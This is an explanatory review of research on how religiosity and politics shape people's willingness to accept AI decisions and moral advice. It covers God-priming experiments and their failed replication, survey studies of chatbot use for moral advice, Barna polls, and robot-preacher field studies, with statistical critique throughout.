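Whether people accept an AI's decision also depends on what it decides. Liu and Moore (2025), in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, tested this in three experiments with a total of 804 participants. Participants read about an AI system that checks the decisions of loan managers or judges and flags unusual patterns. In some versions, the AI's finding fit liberal beliefs, for example that a loan manager was rejecting unusually many same-sex couples. In others it fit conservative beliefs, for example that a judge was ruling against companies unusually often in pollution cases. Participants then said whether the person should be investigated, whether they trusted the AI's judgement and whether the AI was fair.

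In the first experiment, each additional unit of conservatism (roughly one standard deviation) lowered willingness to investigate by 0.16 standard deviations when the finding suited liberals, and raised it by 0.15 (−0.16 + 0.31) when the finding suited conservatives. In the second experiment, the pattern also appeared for trust and fairness. The third experiment measured participants' views on the specific issues, and the pattern held for all their judgements of the AI, even after adjusting for general attitudes to AI.

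In that third experiment, people who liked AI in general trusted the system more (by 0.26 or slightly less, depending on the issue), but they were no more willing to suspend the accused based on its verdict (0.04, which could be zero). Willingness to suspend depended on whether they supported the cause, so a person who dislikes AI can still want to enforce a verdict that suits her.

Liberals were more influenced by their beliefs than conservatives, the opposite of what Liu and Moore had expected. People at the average political position in the first experiment were 0.59 standard deviations less willing to act on a conservative finding than on a liberal one. The gap was 0.90 for people one unit more liberal and 0.28 for people one unit more conservative. Most participants leaned left, so the estimates for strong conservatives are less certain. The scenarios may also differ in ways unrelated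 to politics, since many conservatives probably also object to a bank that turns away gay couples.

The AI in these experiments only raised an accusation, and humans decided what to do about it. The experiments had no human auditor for comparison, so the effect may not be specific to AI. The effect still matters for delegation, because people who let an AI decide must usually commit before they know the result. A religious respondent asked whether an AI should decide on withdrawing life support may be guessing which way it would decide. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports that people expect AI to give more utilitarian answers, which weigh total benefit and harm, and trust it less when it does.

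Religious differences could appear in surveys even if religious people had no objection to machine judges as such. Devout respondents will prefer a doctor if they expect an AI to favour ending treatment. The difference might shrink or reverse if the survey told them that the AI had consistently ruled for continuing it. Researchers could test this by varying the verdict and the decision-maker independently.

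### Separating religion from politics

To separate religion from conservatism, researchers can enter both in one regression:

willingness = a + r × religiosity + c × conservatism + other characteristics

The coefficient r compares people who are equally conservative but differ in religiosity, and c compares people who are equally religious but differ in conservatism. When all three variables are in standard deviations and there are no other characteristics, r can be calculated from the three correlations:

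r = (correlation of religiosity with willingness − correlation of religiosity with conservatism × correlation of conservatism with willingness) / (1 − correlation of religiosity with conservatism²)

In this invented example, religiosity and conservatism correlate at 0.4. Conservatives are warier of AI decisions than liberals in the earlier survey but slightly more willing to accept them in the later one.

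| Survey | Predictor | Correlation with willingness | Coefficient with the other controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Religiosity | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Earlier | Conservatism | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| Later | Religiosity | −0.10 | −0.14 |
| Later | Conservatism | +0.05 | +0.11 |

In the earlier survey, controlling for conservatism halves the coefficient on religiosity, because many religious people are reluctant for the same reasons as other conservatives. In the later survey, the same control makes the coefficient larger. Conservative politics now makes many religious people more willing to delegate to AI, which offsets part of their reluctance. The simple correlation between religiosity and willingness is −0.10 in both surveys, so it doesn't reveal the change. If conservatives have become more favourable to AI since 2021, a study that leaves out politics may now understate the role of religion.

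This method needs enough people whose religion and politics don't follow the usual pattern, such as devout Black Protestants who vote Democratic or secular conservatives. It also assumes that conservatism isn't a mediator, as it would be if church teaching made people conservative.

Mun and colleagues entered religion and political views in the same model, along with age, race, gender and other characteristics. Strong liberals were less willing than moderates to use the AI systems, by 0.34 on a scale from −1 (would not use it) to 1 (would), which is equivalent to 17 percentage points. Religion was not a significant factor, but with 197 participants of various religions, the study could easily have missed a religious difference of ten points. Mun and colleagues do not report the religion coefficients without politics in the model, so it is unclear how much controlling for politics changes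 them.

A much larger study, Flanders and Nungsari's *Conditional Values* (2026), includes values close to both religion and conservatism. They analysed provisional World Values Survey data from 24 countries, where about 33,800 people had judged AI good or bad for humanity. They entered eleven measures together, including secular reasoning (distance from religious authority and inherited family obligations), personal-choice liberalism on matters such as sex and marriage, and coercive order, which covers obedience, security and punishment and resembles the authority foundation.

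In ten mostly secular countries, including the United States, Japan and Sweden, more secular people judged AI more favourably than less secular people who were equally liberal. Personal-choice liberalism had almost no separate association with views of AI there. In Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, the estimate for secular reasoning was negative. The difference between the groups of countries narrowly missed statistical significance, so it only hints that religion's role depends on the country. Flanders and Nungsari do not single out an association with coercive order in any group, which gives no support to the idea that valuing authority makes people favour AI.

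They also sorted respondents into eleven types by their values, without using their answers about AI. Religious people fell into several types. Among those who were religious and restrictive about family morality but not especially concerned with order, 49.1 percent of those who gave a view judged AI good for humanity. Among mainstream religious people with a modest emphasis on order, 60.6 percent did. This difference is consistent with purity and authority having opposite effects, but the two types also differ in nationality and education. Type accounted for only 0.7 percent of the variation in individual views.

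## Experiments that prompt people to think about God

It is hard to tell from surveys whether religion itself changes people's views of AI, because religious and non-religious people also differ in age, country and politics. Researchers cannot randomly assign people to be religious, but they can prompt a randomly chosen half of a group to think about God for a few minutes, then compare that half's answers with the other half's. Psychologists call the resulting state God salience. In 2023 two researchers concluded from such experiments that thinking about God makes people more open to AI. A year later another team repeated five of their eight experiments and found no effect.

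### The 2023 experiments

*Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (Karataş and Cutright, 2023) reports eight experiments with 2,462 participants. The researchers preregistered all eight, recording their plans before collecting the data. Keisha Cutright, a marketing professor at Duke University, had noticed that people often see both religion and technology as making humans less important, according to the Fuqua School of Business's *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*.

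The experiments used writing, music and location to prompt thoughts of God. In one, half the participants wrote about what God meant to them. In another, some patients in a dental clinic's waiting room heard music that evoked God, and others heard secular music. A third compared people closer to a place of worship with people further away. The writing task makes participants think about God deliberately, while the music could work without their noticing. The location comparison is weaker unless people are randomly assigned to locations, because people near a mosque or church may already be more devout.

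Participants then considered recommendations from humans and from AI on choices including films, food, mutual funds, dental procedures and romantic partners. Across these contexts, participants who had been thinking about God relied less on the human and were more willing to consider the AI, though they still did not prefer it. Cutright described the usual preference for humans as "pretty strong" and said that thoughts of God brought it closer to 50/50 in many situations.

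Karataş and Cutright propose that the effect occurs because thinking about something vast and powerful makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans make mistakes. Human advisers then lose some of their advantage over machines. Studies 3 and 4 supported this account. Study 5 found no support for a rival explanation, that people accept AI after thinking about God because both seem mysterious.

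On this account, people lose confidence in human advisers but don't necessarily think better of AI. The account also requires them to overlook that humans design AI systems and choose the data those systems learn from, so a reminder that humans are fallible is also a reason to doubt AI.

Study 6 used observational data on 53,563 people in 21 countries and their use of robo-advisors, which are automated programs that can choose and trade investments on a customer's behalf. This makes it Karataş and Cutright's closest evidence on delegation, and they found that the results were consistent with their experiments. But in a sample that large, even a correlation of 0.01 is statistically significant, so a significant link could still be too small to matter. Religious and non-religious investors may also differ in wealth or in access to banking services.

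### The 2024 replication

Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, repeated the five online experiments, closely following the original procedures. According to FORRT's *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, the effect did not differ significantly from zero, and the correlations between thinking about God and relying on AI were between 0.00 and 0.03 in Studies 1, 2a, 2b and 3.

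| Original study | What it tested | Repeated in 2024? | Correlation in the replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether thinking about God increases openness to AI | Yes | 0.03 |
| 2a | The same, in another context | Yes | 0.02 |
| 2b | The same, in another context | Yes | 0.03 |
| 2c and 2d | The same, in other contexts | No | – |
| 3 | Feeling small and seeing humans as fallible | Yes | 0.00 |
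| 4 | Feeling small and seeing humans as fallible | No | – |
| 5 | Whether God and AI seem similarly mysterious | Yes | Not significantly different from zero |
| 6 | Use of robo-advisors in 21 countries | No (not an experiment) | – |

The result for Study 3 damages the theory most. Karataş and Cutright used that study to explain why thinking about God makes people more open to AI, but the effect did not appear in the replication. Feeling small might still make people doubt human advisers while something else about the prompt makes them doubt AI equally, but nobody has shown this.

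The replication left out Studies 2c, 2d and 4, which did not take place online. Online experiments are easier to repeat than the music experiment, which would require a dental clinic and its patients. The replication therefore did not test whether religious music makes dental patients more willing to consider an AI's advice. The only evidence that it does comes from the original researchers, and the related experiments that others repeated did not produce the same results.

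Moore and colleagues say they cannot identify why the effects may not have replicated. They followed the original procedures so closely that any moderators (factors that make an effect larger or smaller) are "well hidden". They conclude that the evidence is less compelling than the 2023 paper claimed, not that thinking about God never affects how people see AI.

### The original authors' reply

Karataş and Cutright (2024), who wrote the original paper, responded in the same journal with *Reply to Moore et al*. The reply's full title names two possible moderators: how well participants followed the instructions ("manipulation adherence") and what they already thought of AI.

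Participants who write carelessly about God have probably not thought about God much, which weakens the experiment. But a great many would have to do this to hide a real effect. If the prompt has an effect of 0.2 on people who follow it and none on people who ignore it, about 85 percent would have to ignore it for the average to fall to 0.03. *A series of replication attempts of experimental awe-induction effects* gives some idea of how often people ignore writing prompts. It reports a study of 744 people recruited on MTurk, which used writing tasks to prompt awe, pride or neither. The study excluded 21 people, or 3 percent, because they wrote nothing or something irrelevant. More people may have written carelessly, but 85 percent seems very unlikely.

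Analyzing only the participants who followed the instructions can also bias the comparison. People who write a thoughtful paragraph about God are probably more religious than people who don't bother, while an ordinary topic doesn't screen out the non-religious in the same way. Dropping careless writers from both groups may therefore leave the group that wrote about God more religious than the other, a difference that random assignment was supposed to prevent.

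Existing attitudes to AI are a more plausible moderator. If thinking about God works by weakening a preference for humans, it can have little effect on people without that preference. This is consistent with the synthesis by Zehnle and colleagues, which found that average aversion to AI was close to zero in the most recent years. If this is the explanation, the effect has become harder to find and less important, because there is less aversion to remove.

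Testing the idea properly would take a larger experiment in which researchers ask about attitudes to AI before prompting anyone to think about God. Suppose the effect is 0.2 among the half of participants who dislike AI and zero among the rest. Detecting the effect would take about 200 people who dislike AI, but showing that the halves differ would take about 780 people in total from both halves.

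### What the sample sizes imply

The number of people an experiment needs depends mostly on the size of the effect. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, which they call 80 percent power, and they count a result as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 percent of the time. For a correlation r, the required number of participants is roughly:

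n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / arctanh(r))² + 3

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. Because arctanh(r) is almost equal to r when the correlation is small, halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of participants needed. The formula gives just under 200 participants for a correlation of 0.2 and about 8,700 for 0.03.

The 2,462 original participants average 308 per experiment. The table shows how likely an experiment of that size is to detect various effects. The second column converts each correlation into the share of people who would accept an AI's recommendation, assuming the two groups are equal in size and half of all participants accept it.

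| True correlation | Accept the AI without and with the prompt | Participants needed for 80% power | Chance of a significant result with 308 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 48.5% and 51.5% | about 8,700 | 8% |
| 0.10 | 45% and 55% | about 780 | 42% |
| 0.16 | 42% and 58% | about 300 | 80% |
| 0.20 | 40% and 60% | about 190 | 94% |

With 308 participants, a correlation has to be at least 0.11 to be significant. If the true effect were 0.03, any experiment of this size that reached significance in the expected direction would overstate it almost fourfold. Combining all 2,462 participants would give only about a one in three chance of detecting an effect that small.

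Karataş and Cutright used five experiments, Studies 1 and 2a to 2d, to establish the basic effect. If each had 308 participants and the true correlation were 0.03, the chance that all five would reach significance in the expected direction is about 1 in 400,000. With a true correlation of 0.2, it is about 3 in 4. A true effect of 0.03 can't easily explain the original results. Something may have made the effect larger in those samples, or the published experiments may be an unrepresentative selection, and these probabilities don't distinguish between the two explanations. Psychologists have often reported experiments that produced the expected result and left out those that didn't, and preregistering an experiment doesn't oblige anyone to publish it.

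The replications were probably large enough to detect an effect of the original size. The four correlations in the table of replications average 0.02. Even if those replications had only 308 participants each, the plausible range for the average would be about −0.04 to 0.08, which excludes the original correlation of 0.11.

Whether an effect of 0.03 would matter depends on the purpose. Cutright advised companies that more religious areas may be good places to introduce AI recommendations, and that advertisers could use subtle reminders of human smallness. If a company showed such a reminder to a million customers, a three-point difference would mean that 30,000 more of them accepted the recommendation. But a correlation of 0.03 accounts for less than a tenth of 1 percent of the variation between people, which is too little to predict who will accept an AI decision. The effect is also much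 smaller than the differences between countries in Yankouskaya and colleagues' survey.

### The record of religious priming

In religious priming experiments, psychologists expose people to religious words, sounds or questions and then measure what they do. Some of the results have failed to replicate. One prominent claim, from nine experiments published in 2015, was that reminders of God make people take more risks because they expect God to protect them. *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* (Gervais et al., 2020) repeated two of the experiments with 1,104 people in total. None of its four ways of judging a replication supported the original finding.

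Participants in both replications rearranged jumbled words into sentences, and half of them were given some religious words, such as "divine" and "spirit". The first replication had 556 participants and an effect of 0.14 standard deviations, which could easily be chance, compared with 61 participants and an effect of 0.57 in the original study. In the second replication, the effect was slightly negative. Believers in God responded no differently from non-believers.

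Gervais and colleagues also checked whether participants were paying attention, which bears on the argument about adherence. They gave everyone a well-known reasoning puzzle, and both samples clearly showed the usual error. They still found no effect when they restricted the analysis to people who had made no mistakes with the jumbled sentences, though this left only about 160 people in each study. FORRT's *Anticipating Divine Protection?* lists another failed replication from 2023.

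Petrova (2026) describes research in which subtle reminders of God made people more likely to choose junk food, supposedly by leading them to expect divine healing. The reasoning resembles that of the risk-taking studies, so the finding needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

Some religious prompts do seem to affect behavior. *Thinking about God encourages prosociality* (2023) reports field and online experiments in which 4,753 Christians, Muslims, Hindus and Jews in Fiji, the US and the Middle East decided how much money to share with a stranger. Participants gave 11 percent more after being asked to think about their god, an increase equal to about 4 percent of the money available. They were as generous to strangers from other religions as to those from their own.

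The kind of prompt may matter. *Implicit and explicit influences of religious cognition on Dictator Game transfers* reports a preregistered experiment in which people also divided money with a stranger. Those who received an explicit religious prompt gave about 17 percent more than their control group, while those who received an implicit one gave about 6 percent less than theirs. The explicit comparison included 240 people, so chance could account for the 17 percent difference. Still, the larger sharing study and the writing task in the AI experiments both used explicit prompts, so unnoticed prompts probably don't explain the failure of the AI experiments.

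Generosity differs from choosing a film because most religions teach people to be generous. A prompt can remind believers of that teaching and perhaps of a God who is watching. Believers have no comparable teaching about whether to take advice from software. Research on religious music and cheating supports this reading. *Replicating and extending the effects of auditory religious cues on dishonest behavior* suggests that religious music makes people more honest only if they think their religion and morality are inherently linked. The music also reduced cheating most among people who attended rituals often.

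If prompts work by bringing existing associations to mind, thinking about God could move believers in opposite directions on AI. Some might remember human weakness and welcome a second opinion from a machine, while others might remember that God made humans in his image and object to a machine judging them. If a replication finds an average effect of zero, the prompt may have had no effect, or opposite effects may have cancelled out. To tell which, researchers would have to ask participants beforehand what they believe about humans and machines, and check whether the prompt affects the two groups differently.

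### A passing thought and a lifetime of belief

Even if the original experiments had replicated, they would show little about how being religious affects attitudes to AI. Writing about God for a few minutes changes what a person is thinking about, but the change may be gone by the next day. A woman who has prayed every morning for forty years has absorbed teachings about human nature and may consult a priest about hard decisions. Zheng et al. note that religious life includes recurring engagement with meaning, morality and authority, which a writing task can't reproduce.

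Prompts may also have less effect on religious people, the group of most interest here. Cutright notes that they are more likely to have God in mind already. Someone who prayed that morning may not change much on reading the word "God", whereas writing a paragraph about God is unusual for an atheist. An effect found in a mixed group could therefore come largely from people who are not religious.

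The effect of a single prompt may understate the effect of years of worship, because repeated effects could accumulate, or overstate it, because people may get used to the prompts. Following the same people for years would be more informative. The New Zealand survey that Jackson and colleagues used does this, and a similar survey could ask about AI before and after people become religious or leave their religion. Cause would be harder to establish than in an experiment, since a divorce or an illness might change both a person's faith and their views on AI.

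The choices were also mostly minor. Someone who picks a bad film loses an evening, and someone who dislikes a mutual fund can sell it. The dental procedures come closest to a consequential decision, but most people would find it easier to accept an AI's opinion on a crown than its ruling on their benefit claim. The AI only gave advice, so the experiments did not test delegation. Someone who believes that only a human should sentence a defendant has no reason to object to a film recommendation from software.

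### Experiments since 2024

The closest later test of the theory took place in Japan. In *How thinking about God transforms self recognition and AI preferences*, Hitsuwari, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) asked people of different religions to write about either God or their daily activities, then to rate AI-generated art and make investment decisions. The first study compared three religious groups (168 people), and the second covered Christians and Shintoists (120 people). In both, writing about God made people feel smaller, but it didn't make them see humans as more imperfect or change their preferences about AI.

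Thinking about God made participants feel small, but the feeling did not lead them to doubt other humans, so the results supported only the first of the two steps in Karataş and Cutright's explanation. Hitsuwari and colleagues suggest that people in Japan often see the divine as close to them rather than absolute, so feeling small beside it may not imply that humans are deficient. However, the studies could reliably detect only correlations of at least about 0.21 and 0.25 respectively, so they could easily have missed a modest effect on AI preferences.

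Other experimenters have varied the values in an AI's advice instead of prompting thoughts of God. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, surveyed 1,502 US adults in July 2025. Participants read advice for a fictional patient considering freezing her eggs. The advice was labelled as coming from a human nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT, and it was either neutral, conservative (it put starting a family and natural conception first) or liberal (it emphasised reproductive autonomy).

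On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the credibility of the conservative advice at 3.06, the liberal advice at 3.34 and the neutral advice at 3.42. They also found the human nurse more credible than either AI, but the effect of the framing did not depend on who gave the advice or how participants had voted. This contrasts with Liu and Moore, who found that people judged an AI's verdict partly by whether it suited their politics. The framing may have been too subtle to provoke a political response, because the typical participant saw no political bias in any version. A verdict against a particular loan manager or judge makes it much clearer whose side the AI has taken.

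Landrum and colleagues also asked how often participants prayed and how much guidance their faith gave them. People one standard deviation more religious rated the source of the advice 0.05 standard deviations more competent, a barely significant difference. This is an average across the human nurse and the two AIs, and the statistical model doesn't show whether religious people responded differently to AI. Religious people may simply be slightly more trusting of any source of health advice.

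People who were more sceptical of medicine did rate the AI nurse as more competent (a correlation of 0.18), but not the human nurse (−0.08, which could be chance). Like Karataş and Cutright's theory, this suggests that people who doubt human experts may turn to AI. But these people doubted professionals partly because they had confidence in themselves, which is almost the reverse of feeling small. The scepticism scale includes the statement "I understand my health better than most doctors do".

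Other studies have involved both God and machines but did not measure willingness to delegate decisions to AI. For *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning*, researchers asked some participants for reasons for or against believing in God, then measured to what extent they thought a robot in a video had a mind. Someone can think a robot has a mind without wanting it to make decisions. Jackson and colleagues instead tested whether reading about AI affected religious conviction.

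It is hard to find experiments that randomly vary whether a religious leader endorses an AI system, or whether the system states religious values, and then measure acceptance of its decisions. Such an experiment could describe an AI system that decides a benefit claim, and tell some participants that their own church or mosque had approved it. Others could read that a consumer group had approved it, to check that any effect came from religion. If the religious endorsement raised acceptance by ten points more than the secular one among believers, and the two had the same effect among non-believers, detecting the difference between the groups would take about 3,100 people, half of them believers. That is more than Karataş and Cutright recruited for all eight of their experiments.

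## Religious people asking AI for moral advice

Religious Americans ask chatbots for moral advice more often than other Americans do, according to two surveys by Zheng et al. Yet several surveys link religiosity to anxiety about AI, and writing about God for a few minutes doesn't reliably make people more open to it. Asking for advice is not the same as delegating a decision, but someone who consults AI about right and wrong might later be willing to let it decide.

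### Prayer, attendance and asking a chatbot

Zheng et al. surveyed 348 US adults in March 2025 and another 347 that September. They preregistered both surveys, recruited people through Prolific, an online panel that pays research participants, and balanced the samples by sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Nearly three fifths of participants were Christian. Atheists and agnostics made up 24 percent of the March sample and 30 percent of the September sample. Each survey included only four Muslims and four Jews, so the results mostly compare Christians with people who have no religion.

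Participants reported how often they ask an AI chatbot for moral advice, pray, and attend services, each on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more). Zheng et al. averaged the prayer and attendance answers into a score for religious practice. This score correlated with asking a chatbot for moral advice at 0.31 in March and 0.33 in September. Participants' ratings of how religious they were correlated less strongly with asking a chatbot, at 0.21 and 0.27.

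The link remained after Zheng et al. controlled for age, education, income, social status and political orientation. With these controls, each additional point of religious practice was associated with 0.30 points more asking in both surveys, so someone who scored 6 for practice would average 1.2 points more than someone who scored 2. But practice alone accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how much people asked, so some atheists may ask chatbots about moral questions more often than many devout people do.

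### Why religious people might ask more

Zheng et al. offered several possible explanations. Believers are used to consulting clergy, scripture and one another, so they may simply add a chatbot to the list. They may also see it as a moral authority, because it is always available and seems to know a great deal. Many believe that moral questions have objective answers, so it may matter less to them who or what gives the answer. Religion might also make people more open-minded about moral questions, more deferential to authority, or more inclined to see human qualities in things that aren't human.

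Zheng et al. measured the habit of consulting others by asking how often participants sought moral advice from 18 sources. They averaged the answers for 13 of them, leaving out AI, three religious sources and "yourself". The table shows the share of the link between practice and asking a chatbot that each mediator accounted for, on its own and in a model with the others.

| Possible mediator | March, alone | March, together | September, alone | September, together |
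|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking moral advice from many sources | 81% | 72% | 66% | 45% |
| Seeing AI as a moral authority | 38% | 21% | 32% | 23% |
| Open-mindedness on moral issues | 14% | about 0 | 12% | 1% |
| Anthropomorphising AI | Not measured | – | 26% | 3% |
| Deference to authority | Not measured | – | 32% | about 0 |
| Belief in objective morality | 1% | Left out | 4% | Left out |
| No mediator (direct link) | – | 8% | – | 30% |

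The habit of consulting many sources accounted for most of the link between religiosity and asking chatbots for moral advice in March, and nearly half of it in September. This explains little, because asking a chatbot is itself a way of seeking moral advice. It mainly shows that religious participants' use of chatbots was part of a wider pattern, but not why they seek more advice from everyone.

Belief in objective morality did not mediate the link between religion and asking chatbots for moral advice. Religious participants were more likely to think that moral questions have objective answers, but people who thought so did not ask chatbots more often. Intellectual humility did not explain the link either, because religious practice had no detectable association with either of two measures of humility in the March survey.

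When Zheng et al. tested all the mediators together, deference to authority and anthropomorphism added almost nothing beyond seeking moral advice in general and seeing chatbots as moral authorities, though both had seemed to matter before. Deferential people sought more moral advice in general, and people who saw chatbots as humanlike also tended to see them as moral authorities (a correlation of 0.55 after allowing for practice). Deference and anthropomorphism may still play a part, because seeing a chatbot as humanlike could lead someone to treat it as an authority.

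The path through perceived authority is less secure than the table suggests, because Zheng et al.'s mediation models do not control for demographic characteristics and politics. In September, the association between religious practice and seeing AI as a moral authority was no longer significant once they added those controls (0.07, with a plausible range of −0.03 to 0.18). In March it remained significant with the controls (0.20), but the March question asked whether chatbots were trusted authorities for "accurate" moral advice, and Zheng et al. dropped that word in September.

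In the September survey, Zheng et al. asked participants how accessible they found each source of advice. The link between religious practice and asking a chatbot was stronger among people with better access to other advisers, which is evidence against the idea that people turn to chatbots because they have nobody else to ask. Access to chatbots made no significant difference to the link. Zheng et al. conclude that AI complements other advisers rather than replacing them. However, the result did not hold when they used self-rated religiosity instead of practice, or when they asked about interest in AI advice instead of frequency. One significant result among several tests is weak evidence that chatbots won't displace clergy.

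### Shared answer scales and other weaknesses

The questions about prayer, attendance, other advisers and chatbots all used the same scale from "never" to "once a day or more". Some people tend to choose the high end of such scales and others the low end, whatever the question. This habit alone can make unrelated activities appear correlated.

A calculation with invented figures shows how much the habit might matter. Suppose it accounts for a tenth of the variation in every answer, prayer correlates with attendance at 0.6, and the 13 sources of advice correlate with one another at 0.3. Even if religion had no real connection with seeking advice, practice would correlate with asking a chatbot at 0.11 and with the average for the 13 sources at 0.19. Zheng et al. found correlations of about 0.32 and 0.37. The habit would produce about a third of the main link, between practice and asking a chatbot,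 and half of the link between practice and consulting others. To produce all of the main link, it would have to account for nearly 30 percent of the variation in every answer, which seems too much.

Other results suggest that the link is partly real. Self-rated religiosity had different answer labels and still correlated with asking a chatbot. Zheng et al. also report largely the same results when they asked about interest in AI advice, on a scale from "not at all" to "extremely". They excluded people who failed attention checks, which should have removed many careless respondents. The true correlation is probably positive but below 0.3. Zheng et al. discuss only a bias in the opposite direction, that religious people may under-report asking a chatbot because it seems to conflict with their faith. Adding a few questions about unrelated activities, such as how often people cook or check the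 weather, would show the size of the scale effect.

The surveys also can't show that religion came first. A man whose marriage is failing may start to pray more and also ask his sister, a counsellor and a chatbot for advice, so his trouble would explain both the prayer and the chatbot use. The samples are limited too, since devout people who take paid online surveys are probably more comfortable with technology than others in their congregations. The link might be weaker or reversed in countries where fewer people use chatbots or where clergy speak out against them.

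### Practising Christians and their pastors

Zheng et al. did not control for how much people use AI in general, and practising Christians appear to use it more for most purposes. In Barna polls, 44 percent of them said they used AI often or very often in their personal lives, compared with 29 percent of non-practising Christians. They mostly use it for everyday tasks such as looking things up, and only about a third had asked it for spiritual guidance or about the Bible in the past month. Religious people may therefore ask chatbots for more moral advice partly because they use chatbots more in general.

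Barna's figures also show how far pastors differ from their congregations. A blank cell in the table means that Barna's articles give no figure for that group.

| | Practising Christians | Protestant pastors | All US adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI often in personal life | 44% | about 16% | 31% |
| Say AI is improving their lives | 66% | 59% | 53% |
| Call AI a threat | 57% | 72% | 57% |
| Would trust AI with growing spiritually | 48% | 12% | – |
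| Worry that AI will misinterpret scripture | 83% | 94% | 74% |
| Worry about AI becoming a replacement for God | 65% | 79% | – |
| Worry about AI replacing pastors | 72% | 63% | – |

Practising Christians worry more than pastors do about AI replacing pastors, so self-interest can't be the main reason pastors are wary of AI. Pastors are most wary of it when it comes to scripture. They also use AI less, so they may have had fewer good experiences with it. A third of practising Christians want their pastor's guidance on AI, but only 12 percent of pastors feel ready to give it.

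Many Christians would trust AI with their spiritual growth but also worry that it will misinterpret scripture. If 48 percent would trust it and 83 percent worry, at least 31 percent must do both, or about two thirds of those who trust it. Fewer are both very enthusiastic and very worried. Barna's *Christians View AI as a Gift—and a Threat* scored respondents on how much opportunity and how much risk they saw in AI. Among practising Christians, 19 percent scored high on both, compared with 10 percent of non-practising Christians and 7 percent of people with no faith. Age may explain part of this difference, because about a fifth of Gen Z and Millennials scored high on both, compared with 2 percent of Boomers.

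The figures come from two online surveys, one of 1,514 US adults in November 2025 and one of 442 Protestant pastors that December. Barna set quotas to make the samples resemble the population and weighted the results slightly. Its stated margins of error, 2.0 and 2.8 points, are too small for samples of this size; the usual formula gives 2.5 and 4.7. Barna doesn't say how many of the adults were practising Christians, but if a quarter were, the margin for that group would be about 5 points. The gap in trust between practising Christians and pastors is far larger than that. Barna also reports that 34 percent of practising Christians think spiritual advice from AI is as trustworthy as a pastor's, compared with 30 percent of all adults, but that difference is within the margin.

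Barna produced the research with Gloo, a company that sells technology to churches, including AI products. Gloo benefits if church leaders believe their congregations have moved ahead of them on AI. This may have influenced which questions Barna asked and which results it put in its headlines, though it is no reason to think the numbers are false. Barna produced a separate report on church technology in 2026 with Pushpay, which sells donation software to churches.

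### Robot preachers in Kyoto, Singapore and online

Religious people have reacted badly to machines that preach. Jackson and Yam, who also led the research on automation and religious decline, tested this with three colleagues in *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (2023).

The researchers first surveyed 398 visitors to Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto where an android called Mindar gives sermons. The visitors had just heard either Mindar or a human preacher. The researchers gave each of them 1,000 yen (about $8) and invited them to donate some of it to the temple. Of those who had heard Mindar, 68 percent gave something, compared with 80 percent of those who had heard the human. Visitors also rated Mindar as less credible than the human, at 3.12 versus 3.51 on a scale from 1 to 5.

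But visitors were not randomly assigned to a preacher, and the two preachers gave different sermons. Only 39 percent of Mindar's listeners believed in God, compared with 62 percent of the human preacher's, a gap too wide for one sermon to have caused. The difference in donations shrank only slightly after the researchers adjusted for religious beliefs and earlier donations. It was largest among people who found human preachers highly credible and disappeared among those who found them less credible.

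The second study was a randomized experiment at a Taoist temple in Singapore. Over two weeks, the researchers randomly assigned a robot or a human to deliver the same passages from the *Tao Te Ching* on different days. The 239 visitors rated the robot 1.15 points less credible than the human on a five-point scale, and those who heard the robot donated about a quarter less and were less willing to hand out flyers. The analysis treats visitors as independent, but everyone who came on the same day heard the same preacher. The experiment therefore compared perhaps 14 days rather than 239 independent people, so the results are less certain than they look.

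In the third study, 274 American Christians read the same sermon online. Half read that a preacher had written it, and half that an AI program had. On a scale from 1 to 10, the second group rated the AI 4.40 for credibility, while the first rated the preacher 7.55. The AI group also expected to feel less committed to their faith if they heard the sermon in church (5.41 against 6.41). In the researchers' statistical model, people found the AI less credible because they thought it had less of a mind. According to the supplement to *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*, people in Singapore who saw more of a mind in robots also judged the robot preacher less credible than the human, though by a smaller margin.

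These studies measured credibility by asking participants whether the preacher was a good religious role model and believed the message of the sermon. A worshipper who doubts that a robot believes its own sermon may simply think that machines don't have beliefs, and she could still think its advice was good.

### Asking a chatbot and rejecting a robot preacher

The robot studies don't contradict Zheng et al., because Jackson and colleagues compared a machine with a human, while Zheng et al. compared more religious people with less religious ones. A devout woman may trust her priest far more than any chatbot and still ask a chatbot for advice more often than her atheist neighbour. In Barna's polls, for example, practising Christians use AI more than other Americans, but 60 percent of them reject the idea that its spiritual advice is as trustworthy as a pastor's.

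It is still unclear why AI meets more resistance in some religious roles than in others. The robot's body is not the main reason, since Christians in the online study found an AI without a body much less credible than a preacher. That study predates ChatGPT, so most participants had probably never used a capable chatbot. Repeating it now would show whether familiarity has reduced the gap.

Whether AI gives advice or holds authority seems to matter more. Zheng et al. mention an AI "priest" on Catholic.com that lost its clerical title within two days of launch, after a public backlash. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions, some users described AI as a partner in thinking through moral dilemmas, while others objected to giving it any role in shaping moral or religious beliefs. Participants in *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026) had a similar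 concern about AI prayer assistants, and one worried that debating with an AI "may position the system between the user and God".

But advice and authority are hard to separate in practice. Zheng et al. found that people who saw chatbots as moral authorities asked them for advice more often, and religious participants were, if anything, more likely to see them that way. Some believers may object to giving an AI a priest's title but still give its answers about as much weight as a priest's.

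Privacy may also make a chatbot more acceptable than a robot preacher. Participants in the prayer study valued AI as a private and impartial helper, partly because it was outside their social circle and could guide them without threatening their image. A robot preacher, by contrast, speaks in public on behalf of an institution. In Singapore, visitors rated the temple itself 0.80 points less credible on a 5-point scale on days when it used the robot, so part of their objection was to the temple's choice. That objection doesn't apply when someone asks a chatbot a question at home.

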